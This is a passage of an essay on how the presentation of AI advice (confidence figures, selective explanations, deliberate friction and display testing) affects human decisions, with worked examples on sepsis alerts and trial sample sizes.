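| Automation bias | A reason for requiring independent review | Awareness | Training (Declaration); unspecified measures (UN draft) |

The FDA's criteria and the EU's two articles also don't require developers to compare how often people follow wrong advice under different displays. The usability tests that the FDA mentions would check whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, but a doctor could pass such a test and still follow wrong advice.

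## Which principles should govern presentation

Current rules leave most display choices to developers and the organisations that buy their systems. One argument holds that these people must answer for the results:

1. Advice must have some format.
2. The format changes what people decide.
3. No format is neutral.
4. So whoever chooses the format must justify its effects.

The argument comes from a debate about "choice architecture", the arrangement of options in ways that affect what people choose. Sunstein (2016) points out in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that every shop, menu and website has to put something first, so some influence on choice is inevitable.

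### Does every format need a justification?

The first premise holds even when an AI system gives no advice, if the choice of format includes when to show nothing. Silence also affects people, because a doctor who sees no warning may conclude that the patient is safe. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) suggests that withholding some advice may also change how people treat the rest. On this theory, people who consider themselves experts find it tiring to keep deciding whether to trust an AI, so they accept a larger share of its advice when it gives less. People who feel less expert may not get this relief, because they use the AI to make the task itself easier.

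The second premise is often but not always true. Defaults and ranked lists changed decisions a great deal in some experiments, while wording an AI's estimate as a gain or a loss made no measurable difference in others. A critic could say that effects vary too much between tasks to hold anyone to general rules.

The philosophers Ivanković and Moles (2025) account for this variation in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*. They imagine Carolyn, a school cafeteria manager who can reliably predict what pupils will eat under any layout. She has to pick one, so nobody can fairly blame her for influencing pupils, but she is accountable for which influence she picks. Naïve Bill, by contrast, knows the effect of only one layout. If he uses it on his customers, they can fairly complain, because he could have refrained.

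Most designers of AI displays are closer to Bill. The same kind of explanation has helped people catch errors in one experiment and kept them from noticing errors in another. But a hospital can test how a display affects its own doctors, and if it chooses not to, its ignorance is a poor excuse. These mixed results are a good reason to object to rules such as "always show a confidence figure", but they also make local testing more important. Sunstein similarly warns against judging formats in the abstract, since a fair objection to a default may not apply to a warning or a reminder.

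The third premise is true in one sense. In *How Do Physicians Frame Medical Information in Talks With Their Patients?*, researchers reduced physicians' statements to their bare factual content and found that every statement had contained something more. Even in "Then you can continue with it", the word "then" presents the advice as following from what the patient has just said.

Some formats distort much more than others. *Questioning 'Informed Choice' in Medical Screening* cites a study of cervical screening leaflets from 12 countries, in which the median leaflet contained only 4 of 23 relevant items. About a third mentioned possible harms such as false positives, and only one in 12 gave figures for them. A leaflet with figures for both benefits and harms would still have to put one first, but would give readers a much more accurate picture. Similarly, an AI display can make the "accept"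 and "reject" buttons the same size and require the same number of clicks for each.

A change in someone's decision also doesn't prove that a format has harmed them. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* disputes the general rule that rational people must respond identically to logically equivalent statements. If the paper is right, designers can't infer from a framing effect that people are irrational and need steering. They would have to show that the format leads to false beliefs or worse decisions.

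Another objection is that deliberate influence is worse than accidental influence because it puts people under someone else's control. Ivanković and Moles reply with the example of James, who takes over a cafeteria that happens to have the same layout Carolyn chose. He knows how it affects people and leaves it unchanged, so he seems no less responsible than she is. A hospital that knows its alert system leads nurses to overlook certain patients is in the same position, even if nobody intended that effect.

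Designers also cannot rely on people to resist framing. Asking people to give reasons for their choices can reduce framing effects, but Ivanković and Moles point out that nobody can reflect carefully on every choice. A nurse with forty alerts will examine some closely and respond to the rest largely according to how the screen presents them.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that people who choose a format must justify the effects they can foresee or could reasonably have discovered. It doesn't establish which effects are good, so they also need to decide what the format should achieve.

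### Better decisions, accurate beliefs and authority over values

Designers of a display could aim to produce the best decisions, to give people accurate beliefs about the evidence, or to leave value judgements to whoever has the authority to make them. These aims can conflict, but they are usually compatible, since people with accurate beliefs tend to decide better by their own standards.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately created a conflict between reporting confidence accurately and helping people answer accurately. People recruited online did tasks such as naming the period of a painting, then saw advice with a confidence level. The supposed AI advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants. The original confidence levels were roughly calibrated, but some people saw exaggerated ones. In a British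 sample with two tasks, the exaggeration raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points.

The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while people working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, so pushing them towards the advice was likely to help. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the display can mislead users, and say their method is not ready for practical use. They did not test experts or find out what happens as people get used to the exaggeration.

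Accurate confidence figures may not be enough for the best decisions either. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a theoretical result about experts who trust an AI more when its calibrated confidence is higher. Even if these experts are rational, they may be unable to make the best decisions when the AI's confidence fits poorly with their own.

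The conflict is harder to resolve when lives are at stake. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 10% risk of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients, and prompt antibiotics save one in ten of those who have it. The hospital can show the true figure or inflate it to 40%.

| Invented figures | "10% risk" | "40% risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated promptly | 500 | 900 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 50 | 90 |
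| Of these, patients without sepsis | 450 | 810 |
| Lives saved | 5 | 9 |

The false figure saves four more lives but leads to 360 more needless treatments. Whether the doctors' decisions have improved depends on why they did not treat at a 10% risk. Treating at that risk makes sense if missing a case is more than nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. Some doctors may accept that weighting but underestimate how serious a 10% risk is, in which case the exaggeration corrects their mistake. Others may worry more about side effects and antibiotic resistance and treat only above 20%, so the exaggeration misleads them into a decision they would reject if they knew the true risk.

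The hospital could instead use a red banner that reads "10% risk of sepsis. Hospital policy: treat above 8%." This banner is forceful but true, and it shows doctors that the hospital made the value judgement. The hospital has no reason to lie to doctors if this banner also saves nine lives.

If it saves only seven, someone who cares only about outcomes might still prefer the false 40%. But the false number would also affect other decisions. A doctor who believes it may stop looking for other causes, or give the patient an intensive care bed that someone else needs more. Doctors may also learn that "40%" means 10%, as participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to correct an overconfident AI. The exaggeration would then stop working, and doctors might distrust the hospital's accurate figures too. These are strong reasons against exaggeration in a system that people use every day,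 but weaker ones against it in a one-off emergency warning.

Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, offers a different test. He argues that a nudge undermines a patient's consent to treatment if and only if the doctor could not justify it to that patient. A hospital could explain the red banner to its doctors without weakening its effect, but the false figure works only if they don't know it is false. But patients' lives depend on these decisions, so the hospital owes them a justification too, and a patient whose life the exaggeration saved might well accept it.

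Who should set the values also depends on whose life is at stake. *Nudges and hard choices* describes a consensus in medical ethics and law that doctors should benefit patients, but only in ways that respect patients' capacity to decide by their own values. Patients therefore have authority over their own treatment. A dispatcher or an officer decides about other people, so they have a weaker claim to apply their own values, and the software's developer has the weakest claim. If two dispatchers disagree about how bad a false alarm is, the public body that answers for the service should set the cut-off.

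The dispatcher still needs to know what the cut-off is. Zeiser adds that users need to see a system's values or be able to adjust them, because it isn't enough for those values to match the user's by coincidence. A dispatcher who thinks the policy is wrong for a particular caller should be able to depart from it and record why.

This suggests an order of priority for everyday systems. Designers should first rule out formats that mislead people about facts relevant to the decision. The accountable body should then decide how much weight each type of error gets and publish those weights. Finally, designers should choose the remaining format that leads to the best decisions by those weights.

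### Showing explanations only when they are likely to help

If explanations make people more likely to follow advice whether it is right or wrong, a designer might show them only when they are likely to do more good than harm. Khanna and colleagues propose two such policies. One shows explanations only when the AI's confidence is above 85%, and the other shows them only to less skilled users.

They estimate that explaining everything raises accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the confidence policy and 4.7 for the skill policy. But the two higher figures are averages over only the cases in which people see an explanation, about half of the total. The policies change nothing in the other half. The table shows the effects recalculated over all cases, in percentage points.

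| Who sees explanations | Share of cases | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Everyone, when AI confidence is high | 52% | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Less skilled users | 50% | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

On these figures, both selective policies do worse than explaining everything. They avoid most of the harm from wrong advice, though, so they would be better if losing a point to wrong advice mattered more than about twice as much as gaining one from right advice. That could easily be true of a dangerous drug, but Khanna and colleagues make a different argument.

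The confidence policy does poorly because the AI's confidence only weakly predicts whether its advice is right. High-confidence advice was right 74.4% of the time, which implies that the rest was right about 72% of the time. Explanations in this experiment did more good than harm whenever the advice was right more than 44% of the time, so there was no reason to withhold them from lower-confidence advice unless errors carried extra weight. A system that could identify advice that is right less than 44% of the time should probably withhold that advice as well as the explanation.

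Establishing that advice is correct may not be enough to predict whether an explanation would help. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the advice, so a system would have to assess both. Showing help selectively can also make it more persuasive. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found that people without time pressure overrelied on AI advice more often when they saw it only some of the time.

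Other objections to withholding reasons from skilled doctors don't concern accuracy. A patient who wants to challenge a treatment, or an auditor who suspects bias, may need the reasons in the cases where the doctor didn't see them. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that transparency makes audits and appeals easier. Withholding reasons would also make it harder for these doctors to justify their decisions, and in the US it could turn exempt software into a regulated device.

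A hospital could meet much of this objection by storing an explanation for every case, showing it automatically only in some, and letting anyone with a legitimate interest open any of them. Doctors would then have less to read by default. But a stored explanation wouldn't help an auditor if a language model had generated a plausible reason after the fact, because the auditor needs to know what actually produced the advice.

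### Deliberate friction

A designer can keep explanations but make people think before they accept advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* gives a moral reason for doing this. Suppose an officer sees evidence that a target is a civilian but approves the strike because the system is usually right. The officer has given a reason to trust the system, but none that concerns the person the strike would kill. If human approval is meant to provide a judgement on each case, the officer hasn't provided one.

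Someone with no special information may do best to defer to a much more accurate system. But their approval then adds very little protection, and the organisation shouldn't count it as an independent check.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recommends two kinds of friction. A "reflection machine" asks the doctor questions, such as whether they have considered a less likely diagnosis. A "defeater" shows a reason to doubt the advice, such as a warning that the scan is blurred or blood results that fit another disease.

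Some evidence suggests that people over-rely on AI less when a design forces them to engage with the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 participants. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

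Friction can also backfire. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites a study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using the AI's advice because weighing it was so demanding. People may also learn to click through the questions without thinking about them.

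The position of a confirmation step matters too. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with AI, asking users to confirm when they overrode the AI sharply increased acceptance of its advice. A hospital that wants doctors to consider AI advice carefully should therefore avoid requiring confirmation only when they disagree with it.

Friction is more useful under time pressure, but the time it takes is also harder to spare. Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first answered faster than those in the other conditions but relied on it too much. This pattern did not appear without time pressure. Making people answer first could prevent some of these errors, but it would take up some of their limited time.

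A designer can save time by slowing people down only where errors are likely. Suppose 100 recommendations include 20 wrong ones, and a 30-second question cuts the share of wrong advice that people follow from 60% to 30%. Asking it every time takes 50 minutes and prevents six errors, or about eight minutes per error. If 12 of the wrong recommendations are among the 30 with the lowest confidence, asking only about those 30 takes 15 minutes and prevents 3.6 errors, or about four minutes per error. But the other eight wrong recommendations get no extra scrutiny, and if confidence is as uninformative as in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the time saved per error disappears.

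Friction could also depend on the user. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people who relied too much on the AI in the first half tended to do so in the second. People less prone to overreliance did better with the AI's help than either unaided people or the AI alone. An organisation could ask only overreliant users to answer before seeing advice, though it would have to monitor individual staff to identify them.

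None of this suits a ten-second decision like the Patriot crews'.

### A test standard for displays

Since nobody can predict these effects reliably from general principles, organisations should test a display before they depend on it. Khanna and colleagues want regulators to require randomised trials of explanations, and the same reasoning applies to other display choices. A reasonable standard would have these requirements:

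- Randomly assign the format among people who will really use the system, under their normal time pressure.
- Include advice that the testers know is wrong, and cases in which the system should give a warning but doesn't.
- Report how often people follow and reject both right and wrong advice, along with time and workload.
- Repeat the test when the model, its cut-off or its users change substantially.

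Testers can't knowingly give doctors wrong advice about live patients, but they can use past cases with known outcomes. The wrong advice should consist of mistakes the model actually made, because people may find invented ones easier to spot. Each person should see only one format, because behavior can carry over from one condition to the next and blur the comparison. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked under time pressure kept behaving in much the same way after it ended. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that studies often overlook task difficulty, although it can strongly affect how people use advice.

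The trial also has to be large enough. Suppose people follow 30% of wrong advice with the current display, and the hospital wants to know whether a new one cuts this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

independent decisions about wrong advice. If the system is wrong in a fifth of cases, that means about 1,450 decisions per group in total. Detecting a smaller fall, from 30% to 25%, would take about 1,250 decisions about wrong advice, or more than four times as many.

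Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people defer more than others. If each person sees *m* wrong recommendations, the number of decisions has to be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *ρ* measures how similar one person's decisions are. With *ρ* at 0.1, the numbers are:

| Wrong recommendations per person | Decisions about wrong advice per group | People per group |
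|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 4 | 378 | 95 |
| 10 | 552 | 56 |

Khanna and colleagues' experiment shows how quickly a large sample shrinks. Only 1,028 of its 3,855 decisions involved wrong advice, or four per student. If *ρ* was 0.1, they were worth about 790 independent decisions. Divided among the four display groups, that leaves about 200 each, too few to detect reliably even a fall from 30% to 20%. (The students gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so the comparison is rough.)

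The wrong recommendations also need to vary. If hundreds of doctors all see the same three mistakes, the trial measures precisely how people respond to those three but provides little evidence about how they would respond to other mistakes.

The test is harder to run on a more accurate model because wrong recommendations are rarer. If only 5% of advice is wrong, each group needs about 5,800 decisions to include 290 wrong recommendations. Testers can add more mistakes to save time, but people who notice frequent errors may become warier than they would be in normal use. One compromise is to spread the test over several weeks of ordinary work, with a few past cases mixed into each day's training. A new model needs its own test, because people who have learned where the old one fails may trust the new one in cases where it is wrong.
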